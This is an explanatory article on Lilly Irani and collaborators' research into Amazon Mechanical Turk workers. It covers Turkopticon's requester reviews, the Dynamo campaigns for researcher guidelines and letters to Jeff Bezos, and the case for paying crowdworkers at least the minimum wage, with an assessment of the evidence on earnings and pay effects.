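# Lilly Irani's work on crowdworker collective action and fair pay

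## What was Mechanical Turk, and why did its workers have so little power over pay?

Mechanical Turk was Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. It opened in November 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Companies and researchers, known on the site as requesters, posted work that software could not yet do well, such as transcribing short audio clips or deciding whether a photograph broke a website's rules. People in many countries did this work from their own computers, often for a few cents a task. Researchers call people who do this kind of work crowdworkers, and those on Mechanical Turk called themselves Turkers.

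Lilly Irani, a former Google designer who became a communication scholar at the University of California, San Diego, began studying the site in 2008. With M. Six Silberman she founded Turkopticon, a site where workers reviewed requesters. It later became a worker-led advocacy group. Her later joint projects on organising and fair pay started from the same problem, which was that requesters set the price of the work and decided whether to pay after receiving it.

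Mechanical Turk began as a way for Amazon to find duplicate entries in its product catalogue. As Silberman and Irani recount in *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016), vendors kept uploading duplicates, and the company's engineers could not write software to find them. So they built a site where Amazon employees could pick out duplicates in their spare time, then opened it to outsiders and added a way to pay them. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service". Amazon put the workforce at more than 500,000 in 2011, but researchers and requesters thought only about 50,000 were active, roughly three quarters of them in the United States by 2015.

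### One task, from posting to payment

Amazon called each task a "human intelligence task", or HIT. A requester wrote a web form with instructions, set a reward and chose who could do the work. One listing that Silberman and Irani reproduce offered four cents per task for finding images of real estate agents and had 136,725 tasks available. Amazon charged the requester a fee of 20 to 45 percent on top of the reward.

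Requesters could screen workers by country, test results, or approval rate (the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had approved). A worker who met the criteria could preview a task, accept it and complete it within a time limit, or "return" it unfinished for no pay. The requester then had up to 30 days to approve or reject submitted work. If the requester did neither, the site approved it automatically.

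Requesters could refuse to pay for work by rejecting it. Amazon's participation agreement obliged them to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", but Amazon never defined the phrase, and in practice requesters could reject work for any reason or none. They had to type an explanation, but a single "X" was enough. Irani and Silberman note in *Turkopticon* (2013) that the agreement gave requesters full intellectual property rights over every submission, including those they rejected, so workers had no legal recourse against requesters who used their work without paying for it. The two later wrote that this feature had "effectively legalized wage theft", since nobody could distinguish theft from normal use of the site.

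Workers could complain to the requester, who had no duty to reply, or to Amazon, which typically sent a form response. Amazon's agreement stated that it would not help resolve disputes between workers and requesters.

Requesters could post and judge tasks with software, through a programming interface that Amazon supplied, so often no person looked at the work. In one simple arrangement, the software gave the same photograph to two workers and paid both if their labels matched. If the labels differed, it asked a third worker, paid the two who agreed and rejected the other's work, even though that worker might have been right. Checking by hand made little economic sense. In *Microworking the Crowd* (2012), Irani quotes Dahn Tamir, a large requester, as saying that the time spent reading a worker's email "costs more than what you paid them". Another requester told her that he kept workers'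 complaints because they showed how well his algorithm was performing.

A rejection cost the worker a few cents and also lowered their approval rate. More than a third of the tasks in the largest published set of worker logs, discussed below, required a minimum approval rate. Suppose a new worker has submitted 100 tasks and requesters have rejected ten, leaving an approval rate of 90 percent. To reach 95 percent, a plausible cut-off, the worker must complete another 100 tasks without a rejection, and must find them among the tasks still open to someone at 90 percent.

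### What contractor status removed

Amazon required Mechanical Turk workers to agree that they were independent contractors, who have no legal right to a minimum wage or employment benefits in the United States. Irani explains that the law exempts contractors because it assumes they run their own businesses, with some chance of profit and some use for judgment and foresight, which seems a poor description of someone labelling pictures for four cents each.

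American courts had already rejected the contractor label for similar work. In a 1985 case, *Donovan v. DialAmerica*, a company paid home workers by the piece, as contractors, to look up telephone numbers for names printed on cards. The court held that they were employees entitled to the minimum wage. In 2012 an Oregon worker, Christopher Otey, made a comparable claim against CrowdFlower, an intermediary that had posted large volumes of its clients' tasks on Mechanical Turk. He argued that the firm controlled the work so closely that it was his employer. The parties settled in 2015, so the case set no precedent for crowdwork. Irani and Silberman noted in 2013 that no court had tested Amazon's own use of the label.

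### What workers earned

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on pay. It uses logs from a browser plugin that workers chose to install, which recorded when a worker accepted each task, when the worker submitted or returned it, and what it paid. The logs cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. Timing each task separately puts the median worker's earnings at $1.77 an hour, and merging overlapping tasks into continuous sessions puts them at about $2. Only 4 percent of workers averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The median figures are close to those from a 2008–2009 survey of workers, which found pay of under $2 an hour.

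Yet the average requester in the same data paid $11.58 an hour. How can both be true?

This average is high partly because it counts every requester once, however much work each one posted. About 3,700 requesters appear in the logs with a single task, while one appears with 405,709. The high-volume work tended to pay badly. Data transcription, for example, accounted for about 314,000 tasks, at a median of $1.24 an hour. Half of all requesters paid less than $4.57 an hour, but a few very generous ones raised the average considerably.

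Unpaid time explains the rest. The requester figure covers only tasks that workers submitted, whereas the worker figure also includes those they gave up on and returned. Returned tasks took 45,778 of the 143,981 hours in the logs. Workers spent about 4,600 more hours in the short gaps between tasks, presumably searching for the next one or waiting for pages to load. Rejected work took very little time. Among the 30 percent of tasks whose outcome the plugin captured, requesters rejected 0.6 percent, which came to 240 hours.

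So outright refusal to pay explains almost none of the low hourly figure. The threat of refusal may explain more. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned doubtful tasks to protect their approval rates, which would mean that some of the time lost to returns was spent avoiding rejection. The plugin did not record why workers returned tasks, however, and broken forms or poor instructions could also have been reasons. The figure for hours lost to returns is probably also too high. Workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, so the recorded time could include time a task spent in a queue before the worker returned it untouched. Removing the overlaps reduces total working time from 143,981 hours to 98,427.

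The sample may also be unrepresentative, since workers opted in to the plugin and highly experienced ones may not have bothered with it. Half of those in the data logged about six hours or less, so the median could describe people who were still learning the site. But light users do not account for the low result, because dividing all the pay in the logs by all the session time gives roughly $2.50 an hour, based on the averages that Hara and colleagues report.

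Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) report much higher pay in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?* and call the $2 figure an outlier. Using data from 26 million completed assignments, they estimate that mean pay was $5.48 an hour in late 2015 and rose to $6.85 by the end of 2019. All of them were affiliated with CloudResearch, a company that sells researchers access to crowdworkers and tools for running studies on them. They disclose this, and the analysis depended on the company's database, but the company had an obvious stake in whether academics considered Mechanical Turk ethical.

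The two results conflict less than they seem to. Moss and colleagues timed each assignment from start to finish, which leaves out time spent searching for tasks and on work that was abandoned. Their data also come from studies run through CloudResearch, and surveys paid better than bulk transcription. Above all, they averaged over tasks rather than workers. Hara and colleagues also did this in a side calculation and got a mean of $6.53 an hour, excluding tasks that paid nothing. This kind of mean counts a thirty-second task at a good rate as much as a ten-minute task at a bad one, so it is well above what a worker would earn in an hour.

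Moss and colleagues defend the mean because a median discards earnings from the occasional well-paid task. That objection is fair, but the pooled figure of about $2.50 includes all earnings and is still low. Most likely, workers earned $2 to $3 per hour at the screen in 2014–2017, and $5 to $7 per hour spent strictly inside academic studies. Pay may have risen afterwards, as the CloudResearch series suggests, but even the highest half-year mean in that series was below $7.25.

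Their surveys of about 4,100 US workers suggest that hardship was not uniform. Some 56 percent described Mechanical Turk as paid leisure and 7.5 percent as full-time work. On average, they said 85 percent of requesters treated them fairly, compared with 74 percent of employers elsewhere. But 65 percent thought they were underpaid, compared with 43 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll, and a fifth used the money for essential living expenses. For that fifth, walking away from a bad requester in protest meant losing income they needed.

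### Keeping workers out of sight

Irani and Silberman argued in 2013 that Mechanical Turk's rules favoured requesters so heavily because the site depended on keeping workers invisible. Programmers could send tasks to people with the same kind of command they used to call up computing power, and the answers came back as data, so they did not need to know who had done the work. In their view, this concealment was part of what Amazon was selling. It let requesters see themselves as "builders of innovative technologies, rather than employers unconcerned with working conditions". It also made workers interchangeable. A worker who gave wrong answers in protest would fail the automated checks, and one who quit would hardly be missed among tens of thousands.

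The claim that the design favoured requesters is well supported, since anyone could see it in the rules on rejection and disputes. The claim about how requesters saw themselves rests on less evidence, namely interviews with four of them, many conversations and some time at industry events. Irani and Silberman also give a plainer explanation than invisibility. Amazon earned fees on the volume of tasks and had more workers than it needed, so it had little reason to put workers first.

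They built Turkopticon so that workers could evaluate requesters, not just the other way around. In 2008 they had posted a task on Mechanical Turk asking workers to draft a "Bill of Rights". Of 67 respondents, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections and 26 wanted faster payment. Fourteen mentioned fair compensation, and only seven explicitly asked for a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Based on these complaints, Turkopticon let workers score requesters on pay, fairness in approving work, speed of payment and communication, and add a written comment. A browser add-on showed the scores beside each requester's name in Amazon's task list, where workers chose tasks. To guard against retaliation, the site partly hid reviewers' email addresses.

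Turkopticon launched in January 2009 with 300 reviews that CrowdFlower, then called Dolores Labs, had paid workers to write. CrowdFlower later received more low ratings than any other requester. By January 2016 the site held 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, although only about 1,000 people posted in a typical month. Silberman and Irani cite an experiment by the economists Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov, who found that effective wages were about 40 percent higher with well-reviewed requesters than with others, which suggests that the reviews were informative. The economists also found that well-reviewed requesters attracted workers nearly twice as fast, which suggests that workers acted on the reviews.

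Reviews could steer workers towards better requesters and deprive bad ones of some labour, but they could not change the agreement that every worker had to accept. Requesters could still reject work without cause and keep what they rejected, and the contractor clause still applied. Bad requesters were also hard to avoid, because one 2015 study found that 10 percent of requesters posted 98 percent of the tasks. Amazon had the best evidence because it knew every requester's true rejection rate, but it did not publish such figures when at least one worker asked it to.

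Irani and Silberman had hoped that Amazon would build its own protections, but by 2013 it had not. They conceded that Turkopticon helped to legitimise the marketplace by making it safer to use. Pressing Amazon to change its rules would have required many workers to act at once, and their circumstances made this hard. In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016), Irani and Silberman describe a workforce with high turnover, scattered across forums that sometimes splintered after arguments. Many Turkers valued their independence, some distrusted unions, and others kept quiet because they feared that Amazon would close their accounts.

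## How did Dynamo help workers act together, and where did it struggle?

Dynamo was a website, launched in 2014, on which Mechanical Turk workers could propose, debate and run campaigns. Niloufar Salehi of Stanford University led the project, and Irani was one of her collaborators. *We Are Dynamo* (Salehi, Irani and colleagues, 2015) describes a year of fieldwork among workers, the resulting site, and the difficulty of turning discussion into action. Two of the paper's seven co-authors, Kristy Milland and a person known as Clickhappier, were Mechanical Turk workers.

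The researchers read public forums, posted surveys on Mechanical Turk and talked with more than 100 workers, mostly by email, chat and private message. They found that Turkers already helped each other a good deal. Members of one forum raised about $200 so that a family in hardship could give its daughter a Christmas. Efforts like this worked because people could contribute separately and nobody objected. The forums did much worse when a group had to reach agreement or share a burden.

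High turnover and the fear of losing an account made such agreement harder to reach. Some workers also worried that requesters would blacklist them as agitators, or that higher wages would drive requesters away. Nobody had a way to contact everyone else on the site.

Members of different forums disagreed about what made a good worker, and their arguments could grow into what Turkers called "mega-drama". In a 2025 chapter, Irani recalls that some workers were afraid even to talk on the forums about organising.

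Most of the workers the researchers consulted thought a union was impractical, and many doubted that a single voice could represent them. Irani also points out that American antitrust law treats independent contractors as businesses, so those who negotiate together risk accusations of price fixing.

The researchers first proposed a protest in which workers would deliberately submit bad work so that a low-paying requester could not use the results. Workers hated the idea, and the team then decided to build a place where workers could choose their own actions.

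### How the site worked

Salehi and colleagues wanted Dynamo to produce groups just large enough to act, or "unities without unions". To join, a worker had to complete a HIT that the team posted on Mechanical Turk and restricted to people with more than 100 approved tasks. This requirement gave members some assurance that they were talking to fellow workers.

The HIT supplied a one-time registration code. The team kept no record of which worker ID went with which Dynamo account, because workers expected Amazon to retaliate. One worker suspected Amazon would subpoena the site's records to find out whom to suspend.

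The site then generated a random screen name made of an adjective and an animal, such as "light_dragonfly" or "excited_iguana". Workers could generate new names until they got one they liked. The names protected workers from Amazon and requesters. They also concealed which forum each person came from, which made discussion between rival communities friendlier. The researchers had worried that the names would cut people off from their existing friends, but forum members kept each other informed behind the scenes.

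The protection was incomplete because workers got their codes through a HIT on Amazon's own site. Amazon could presumably see who had completed the HIT, even if it could not tell what they went on to write. Using a HIT also meant that Dynamo needed an Amazon account to admit new members.

After joining Dynamo, a worker could pitch an idea in up to 140 characters. Short pitches suited workers because they were giving up paid time to use the site. Others voted the idea up or down, and the site automatically opened a discussion thread for it. An idea became a campaign when it had at least 25 upvotes and more upvotes than downvotes. Members could then write documents together on a wiki and add buttons for actions such as signing a declaration. The site subscribed everyone who had upvoted the idea to the campaign's thread, and the Dynamo team emailed occasional progress summaries.

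In the first six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. Some workers wanted a worker-run alternative to Amazon's "Masters" certification, whose criteria were opaque. Others suggested publishing workers' correspondence with requesters or building a worker-run marketplace.

Dynamo had signed up less than 1 percent of Mechanical Turk's active workers, even on the low estimate of 50,000. Salehi and colleagues wanted small groups of motivated people, including some who could connect the forums, and had not set out to recruit everyone. *Crowd Guilds* (2016), a later proposal to build worker-led reputation into crowdwork marketplaces, likewise describes Dynamo as a source of strategies for small groups, and notes that large-scale action is harder to organise from forums outside the marketplace.

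### The guidelines for academic requesters

The larger campaign began with an experiment on Turkopticon. Shortly before Dynamo's launch, an academic posted fake requesters and reviews on the site to measure how ratings affected workers. Some Turkers noticed that something was wrong but could not tell whether it was a scam, vandalism or research. According to the guidelines workers later wrote, which Turkopticon (2014) now hosts, they spent at least 50 hours over two days finding out.

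An institutional review board (IRB), a university committee that vets research on human subjects, had approved the experiment. Workers concluded that IRBs did not understand crowdwork well enough to protect them. They believed the researcher had damaged the trust that made the ratings useful and had caused them many hours of unpaid, anxious work. A group of Turkopticon's maintainers and users suggested writing ethical guidelines for IRBs and requesters.

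Several workers offered to lead while people were still angry. Weeks later the draft was half finished and full of "TODO" notes, and few people were still contributing. One worker saved it by spending twenty hours finishing it. Salehi and colleagues call this loss of momentum "stalling". In their account, a drop in activity leads to a further drop, because members who see it become less willing to give time to something that might fail. Stalling often began when nobody knew what to do next, or when the next step was too much for one person.

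The draft also met "friction", the researchers' term for criticism and conflict that threaten a campaign. One passage advised requesters on asking workers to install software, such as a screen recorder, though Amazon's rules forbade such requests. A worker who had been involved earlier came back, objected to the passage and complained that the whole document was too technical. Two workers then argued so heatedly over the passage that discussion of everything else stopped.

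Disputes like this could have ended the campaign. Some critics threatened to withdraw their endorsement and tell the rest of their forum to do the same, and the document could hardly have claimed to represent workers in general without the support of several forums. The researchers separated the specific objection about software from the general unhappiness and dropped the disputed point. The version dated 2 October 2014 notes only that Amazon prohibits requesters from requiring downloads and that some workers will refuse them as a security risk.

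After a final week for comments, workers began collecting signatures, first in their own forums and then among researchers. Drafting and the first push for signatures took just over a month. In total, 171 workers and 45 researchers signed.

In the document, workers asked academics to give their names and universities, estimate honestly how long a task would take, approve work within about seven days, and pay at least ten cents a minute.

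Some of the advice concerned harm that researchers might cause without realising it. Academics sometimes blocked earlier participants to keep them from taking a survey twice, but a block could lead Amazon to suspend the worker, usually permanently. Other requesters had rejected large numbers of people for entering the wrong completion code, when the requesters' own databases had failed to store the codes correctly. The guidelines tell researchers to learn how to reverse a rejection before making one, because rejections became permanent after thirty days.

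It is much less certain whether the campaign changed what researchers did. One worker was pleased to find Dynamo's recommendations on the last page of an academic survey, and members of one forum added an invitation to sign the guidelines to their forum signatures. Salehi and colleagues did not measure how the signatories treated workers before and after signing. Researchers who already agreed with the guidelines were probably the most likely to sign them.

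### The letters to Jeff Bezos

Milland, who worked on Mechanical Turk full time, started the second campaign. She wanted workers to write to Bezos about their lives and their work, partly because they were tired of press stories that presented them as helpless victims. In *If he just knew who we were*, Panteli, Rapti and Scholarios (2019) studied the letters and the forum where workers prepared them. The organisers wanted a positive tone, telling participants that "this is not an airing of grievances, this is an introduction". They asked writers to say that Turkers were human beings, that they were skilled, and that they needed better communication with requesters and Amazon.

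The idea drew 50 upvotes and became a campaign in early October 2014. Supporters made banners for their forums and raised $60 to advertise on Mechanical Turk with a HIT that paid people to take a three-minute break and read about the campaign.

After weeks of discussion, only six workers had submitted letters. The organiser wrote to the researchers that nobody seemed interested, and that one critic kept calling the approach wrong without suggesting a better one. Some of the researchers knew journalists who covered this kind of work and, with the group's permission, asked them for advice on publicity. One journalist's enthusiasm revived the campaign. The team regularly emailed everyone who had upvoted the idea, and set a deadline for having letters ready to show a journalist. More activity followed in December, when *The Guardian* ran a story whose headline quoted Milland's letter: "I am a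 human being, not an algorithm".

By the time Salehi and colleagues finished their paper, 21 workers had posted letters publicly. Panteli and colleagues count 31 letters from 30 people by January 2015, when the campaign ended. Six of the writers were Indian, one was Canadian and the rest were American. Seven letters were entirely positive about Mechanical Turk. In the others, workers raised problems but often also expressed affection for the site. The writers' demands included a formal grievance process, better tools for workers and secure payment for those in India.

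UC San Diego's *Honorable Mention at CHI 2015*, a short notice about the Dynamo paper, lists press coverage in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, *The Daily Beast*, *Engadget* and *The Guardian*.

If the campaign won any concession from Amazon, it was most likely a change in how the company paid Indian workers. Amazon had paid them by cheque, and the forum's leader announced that the campaign had got it to pay them directly instead. This would have mattered a good deal to them. But the claim that the letters caused the change rests on the leader's announcement, and Panteli and colleagues call the campaign's overall effectiveness "inconclusive".

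The larger demands didn't get far either. Irani later wrote that in Turkopticon's first decade, up to 2019, Amazon did nothing about the underlying causes of the harms workers reported there. The letters seem to have drawn public attention and may have led to a payment fix, but they don't seem to have changed the balance of power between workers and requesters.

It is also unclear how many workers wanted the attention. In *Voices of Workers*, Du and Lease (2022) analysed 26 threads posted over about six years on a Reddit forum for Turkers. In these threads, journalists or researchers asked for interviews, or members discussed press coverage. The first reply to an interview request was often hostile. Workers wanted payment for their time, and several said that reporters had misrepresented them. One wrote, "Talking to journalists is literally putting your income at risk for no reason". Some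 feared that bad publicity would scare off requesters and that good publicity would attract more workers to compete for the same tasks.

Like the letter writers, these workers disliked the sweatshop stories, but they drew the opposite conclusion and wanted the press to leave them alone. The threads may exaggerate the hostility, because people with a grievance against journalists had more reason to reply. Even so, workers were too divided for the thirty letter writers to represent them all.

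### How the researchers kept campaigns going

Stalling and friction were hard to address separately, because a decision that got a campaign moving could anger people who disagreed with it, and fear of that conflict could keep people from deciding anything. Salehi and colleagues describe four ways of dealing with this.

The researchers who ran Dynamo set deadlines for arguments. In the dispute over software downloads, they asked the two workers whether a date for reaching agreement would help. One replied that it was time to wrap things up, if possible "without unnecessary sacrifices". Members could negotiate the date, but once they agreed on one, they were expected to have proposals ready by then.

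A second method was for the researchers to act first and offer to undo what they had done. As the deadline for the guidelines approached, nobody had written the section on what workers should do about violations. The researchers drafted three template emails: one to tell a requester about the problem, one to warn of further steps and one to complain to the IRB. This started a new dispute, as the worker who had led the writing objected that Dynamo should add to workers' options, not limit them. The researchers withdrew the offending wording, and by then people were working on the section again.

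People editing the wiki had to say explicitly that others could undo their changes. When one researcher made edits without saying so, a worker who disliked them held back for fear of "stepping on toes", even though wiki software makes edits easy to reverse. The work resumed once the researcher made clear that she did not mind.

The team also tried to "produce hope" by giving people a believable picture of success. They arranged for a major academic blog to publish the guidelines, so that contributors had a definite goal. In the letter campaign, an organiser answered a doubter by reporting that two members had already written and received personal replies, one of which had led to action.

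The last method, "reflect and propose", was to restate a critic's objection and suggest a specific response, ideally one that people could answer with a yes or no. One worker feared that the letters would attract legislators' attention and put all crowdwork at risk. The team invited him to help edit the campaign's goals and to write his own letter explaining his concern. Workers sometimes rejected the team's proposals as inadequate, but in doing so they often came up with something they preferred.

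Salehi and colleagues use the term "tactical publics" for groups that form around an action. They take the idea of a public from the philosopher John Dewey, who used the word for people who come together over an issue that affects them. A tactical public has to choose an action and carry it out, not just discuss the issue. They argue that this takes extra work, much of it emotional: calming people down, summarising what they want, and taking the blame when a decision is unpopular.

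### How far can the findings be trusted?

The people who reported these results also helped produce them. They mediated disputes, wrote parts of the guidelines and found the journalist, then judged which of their interventions had worked. They are open about this, and two of them were workers, but their dual role is still a reason for caution. An outsider might have given more weight to the workers' own efforts, such as the twenty hours of work that rescued the draft.

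There was no comparison group either. Both campaigns had the researchers' help, so nobody knows how they would have gone without it. In the letter campaign, the journalist's advice, the emails and the deadline came close together, and any one of them might have made the difference. "We Are Dynamo" also does little to explain why the other twenty ideas never became campaigns. Some would have needed Amazon's cooperation, and others may just have lacked votes.

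The evidence is good enough to show how both campaigns nearly failed. It gives weaker support for the four remedies, which "We Are Dynamo" suggests people could use in other online communities.

Workers accepted the team's interventions because they had come to trust the people making them. Salehi had spent a lot of time talking with workers and admitting mistakes before she became the only person who could edit the wiki's locked pages, and even then she announced changes in advance so that others could object. "We Are Dynamo" stresses that nobody could have written this labour into the software, and that some of it cannot scale. This is probably the paper's most useful finding, and it remains valid even if the particular remedies do not work. The site made it easy to gather support for an idea, but somebody still had to work patiently to get people to finish it.

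### After the campaigns

Dynamo was hard to sustain. Turnover was high, so it constantly needed new members, but it could admit them only through a HIT on Amazon's own marketplace. Its campaigns also relied on a few researchers and workers with limited time.

In 2019, Irani set out to build a lasting, worker-led organisation through Turkopticon. Turkopticon also took over hosting the guidelines and invited readers to help update them.

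## Should researchers pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage?

The Dynamo guidelines asked academics to pay at least ten cents a minute. In March 2018, Silberman, Irani and four co-authors went further in "Responsible Research with Crowds: Pay Crowdworkers at Least Minimum Wage", published in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The article addressed researchers, who already worked under rules about the ethical treatment of the people they study. One co-author, Rochelle LaPlante, was a professional crowdworker.

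### The argument for a wage floor

Silberman and colleagues begin by noting that most people do crowdwork mainly for money, so they treat the tasks as work, not as a hobby or a favour to science. A sizeable minority also depend on the income. In a 2015 survey by the International Labour Organization, 38 percent of 573 American respondents said crowdwork was their main source of income, and 15 percent said it was their only one. In a 2016 Pew survey of 3,370 Mechanical Turk workers, a quarter of the American respondents said the site provided all or most of their income. Pew also found that roughly half of the workers made less than $5 an hour.

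Estimates of the size of this minority vary with the question and the sample. Silberman and colleagues concede that nobody could be sure any survey of crowdworkers was representative. But their argument doesn't depend on the exact share, because a researcher posting a survey could not tell which respondents needed the money for rent.

As independent contractors, these workers had no legal right to a minimum wage. Silberman and colleagues argue that research ethics often requires more protection than the law does, and that this should include a minimum wage when money is people's main reason for taking part. They add that workers had asked for this in the Dynamo guidelines, and that researchers have an ethical duty to take such requests seriously.

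This last premise is questionable because ten cents a minute is $6 an hour, which was below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. The version of the 2014 guidelines hosted by Turkopticon describes paying less than ten cents a minute as coercion, but it also reports that workers' ideas of fair pay range from $6 to $22 an hour and mentions "excellent arguments to pay more".

The workers' figure for fair pay had apparently risen by 2017. The Bureau of Economic Interpretation's *Payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, a template email from that year for academics whose papers reported low pay, quotes the Dynamo guidelines as defining underpayment as anything below the federal minimum. That sentence does not appear in Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, a copy of the guidelines' page on wages, which describes minimum-wage laws only as a common benchmark. But there is other evidence of a rise. *Pay for performance,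 satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) cites a poll in which workers put fair pay just above $7.25 an hour, up from an earlier standard of $6. A worker quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* complained that people often recommended ten cents a minute as good pay, "but $6/h is an awful pay rate".

### The survey its authors disowned

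In 2010, five of the article's six authors published a study of who worked on Mechanical Turk, which reported that workers earned just under $2 an hour on average. Other researchers then cited this figure to justify paying similar rates, which gave the five a particular reason to write the article.

*Who are the Crowdworkers* (Ross, Irani and colleagues, 2010) reports four surveys conducted on Mechanical Turk during 2009, which asked workers how much they earned and how many hours they worked each week. Workers answered in ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate an hourly wage. In November 2009 this came to $2.30 for Americans and $1.58 for Indians. Respondents chose to take part, and nobody could check their answers.

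In 2018 the authors said the wage figure was outdated and came from a sample that might not be representative. They said they had reported the wage without endorsing it. They had already asked researchers to stop citing the study, and they left it out of their own reference list. In the original paper, they had questioned whether researchers should rely on such low wages or even try to push them lower.

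The estimate may well have been about right, since Hara and colleagues later analysed work logs and found a median of about $2 an hour. The mistake was to treat what the market paid as evidence of what researchers ought to pay, and a more accurate survey could have been misused just as easily. Ross and colleagues paid ten cents for a survey that took about two minutes, or $3 an hour. That was above the average they found but less than half the federal minimum, so it would have broken the rule they later proposed.

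### What the rule required

In 2018, Silberman and colleagues said researchers should pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage at the requester's location, wherever the worker lived. They called this "a defensible lower limit". In 2017 it was $7.25 an hour where only the federal minimum applied, and $11 in Massachusetts.

Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so a requester had to estimate how long the work would take. Suppose a researcher who owes $7.25 an hour expects a survey to take ten minutes and sets the reward at $1.21. If workers actually need twenty minutes, they earn only $3.63 an hour. To make up the difference, the researcher owes each worker a bonus of about $1.21, or $605 for 500 workers.

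The guidelines' page on wages suggests basing such bonuses on the mean or median completion time. This is practical, but slower workers still earn less than the minimum wage. Someone who needed thirty minutes would receive $2.42 with the bonus, or $4.84 an hour.

The rule also covered only time spent on the task. The same page lists the unpaid work around it, including searching for tasks, taking qualification tests and writing to requesters, and notes that workers paid self-employment tax. If a worker spent fifteen minutes of every hour on this unpaid work and earned $7.25 an hour for the rest, the real wage would be $5.44 before tax. So a worker could earn less than a minimum-wage employee even if the requester followed the rule.

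On Amazon's own site, requesters had to send bonuses one at a time or use command-line tools, which many could not use. Silberman and colleagues asked platforms to make paying bonuses easier. TurkPrime, a separate service that worked with Mechanical Turk, could already send bonuses to many workers at once, so part of the problem may have been that researchers did not know the alternatives. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* (Keith, Tay and Harms, 2017) recommended TurkPrime for this and other purposes.

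*Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) automated the calculation as well. Michael Bernstein had also worked on Dynamo. A requester added one line of code to the task's web page. The script had workers report how long the task took, combined their answers, and paid a bonus if the reward fell short of the minimum wage. In the example above, it would estimate that the survey took about twenty minutes and pay the missing $1.21.

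Workers had a financial reason to exaggerate their times, but Whiting and colleagues found that the reported times were close to those they observed. The script's estimates of fair payment were also more accurate than requesters' own. The script solved the problem of accidental underpayment, but researchers who were content to underpay could leave it out.

In the article's other guidelines, Silberman and colleagues asked researchers to reverse mistaken rejections, answer questions quickly, fix faults that workers pointed out, and treat workers at least as well as they would a colleague in the same room. They also urged IRBs to consider the view that researchers should generally pay the minimum wage, because crowdworkers, unlike most other research participants, took part in studies primarily as workers.

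IRBs may have had little influence over some of this work. In *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021), Shmueli, Fell and colleagues examined 703 language technology papers that used crowdworkers, all from three leading conferences, and found that only 14 mentioned IRB review or exemption. Researchers in that field often assumed that people who labelled data were not human subjects, but Shmueli and colleagues argue that the federal definition is less clear.

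### Does better pay produce better research?

Silberman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig for their claim that "fair wages lead to higher quality crowdsourced research", but the study only weakly supports it.

Litman and his co-authors compared the internal consistency of American and Indian workers' responses, meaning how well each person's answers to related questions agreed. Keith and colleagues report that pay made no significant difference among the Americans. Among the Indians, consistency improved when pay rose above the Indian minimum wage but fell when pay went much higher. These differences were very small, and Keith and colleagues think they may have been due to chance. In other experiments they reviewed, higher pay brought in responses faster but did not make them more accurate.

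Auer and colleagues tested the effect of pay by giving 359 American workers a survey that took about half an hour and inviting them back later for a second. The first survey paid 50 cents, $1 or $2. The second paid the same amount, twice as much or four times as much. Pay had no substantial effect on performance, which they judged partly by whether people passed attention checks and gave consistent answers. But it had a large effect on how many came back. Only 18 percent of the lowest-paid group completed the second survey, compared with 70 percent of the highest-paid. Better-paid workers also considered their pay fairer.

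The experiment does not really test the minimum wage, however. Auer and colleagues found from completion times that only one of their nine groups had earned more than $7.25 an hour, and most had earned less than $3.50.

However, Robertson and Yoon's experiment for legal scholars, *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected workers' effort and attention. Some workers made a similar point. In *Frustration and ennui*, one said that people would probably rush through an underpaid task to reach a decent hourly rate.

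Higher pay speeds up recruitment and helps to keep people in studies that need them to return. It may also improve the answers in some designs, but the 2018 article's claim about this was far too confident. The ethical argument for fair pay does not depend on better answers. If anything, it matters more if low pay does not harm the data, because researchers then have little selfish reason to pay properly. Auer and colleagues similarly write that low pay may not reduce performance, but that researchers still have an obligation to treat workers fairly.

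### Would a minimum wage leave less work?

Some Turkers worried that higher wages would drive requesters away. The best evidence on this comes from another kind of online marketplace, where workers applied for jobs such as data entry or programming and named their own hourly rate. Horton (2017), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, randomly assigned minimum wages to employers there. Of the 159,656 job openings in his experiment, about three quarters had no minimum, and the rest had a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. The site told applicants who bid below the minimum that they had to raise their bid to apply. Neither employers nor applicants knew about the experiment.

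The $4 minimum raised the average wage of hired workers by about 15 percent. It reduced the share of openings that led to a hire by about 2 percentage points, from 35 percent. The effects were larger in jobs that Horton predicted would pay $5 an hour or less. In those jobs, the $4 minimum reduced the share that led to a hire by about 4 points, from 38 percent, and both the $3 and $4 minimums reduced hours worked by more than 25 percent among those hired.

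Hours fell partly because employers chose more productive people, who finished sooner. Horton estimates that this could explain about half of the drop. His results for the low-wage jobs imply, very roughly, that total pay stayed about the same while hours fell and more of the work went to stronger candidates.

The marketplace later imposed a minimum wage on everyone. Workers who had been earning less than the new minimum raised their bids and became substantially less likely to be hired. The 2017 paper gave only suggestive evidence that employers also posted fewer low-wage jobs, but in the published version Horton (2025) reports a large reduction in postings for the affected jobs.

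These findings raise a serious concern about the least experienced workers, but they don't apply directly to academic research on Mechanical Turk. Horton's minimums were well below $7.25, so a higher one might have reduced the available work further. On the other hand, the employers in his study chose among applicants. A requester on Mechanical Turk usually took whoever accepted the task first, and could favour stronger workers only by setting stricter requirements, such as a higher approval rate.

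Many academics also had a fixed budget. With $1,210 for rewards, a researcher could buy 1,000 responses at $1.21 each or 500 at $2.42. Workers as a group would receive the same amount either way, but at the higher rate they would do half the work. The main drawback would be a smaller sample for the study.

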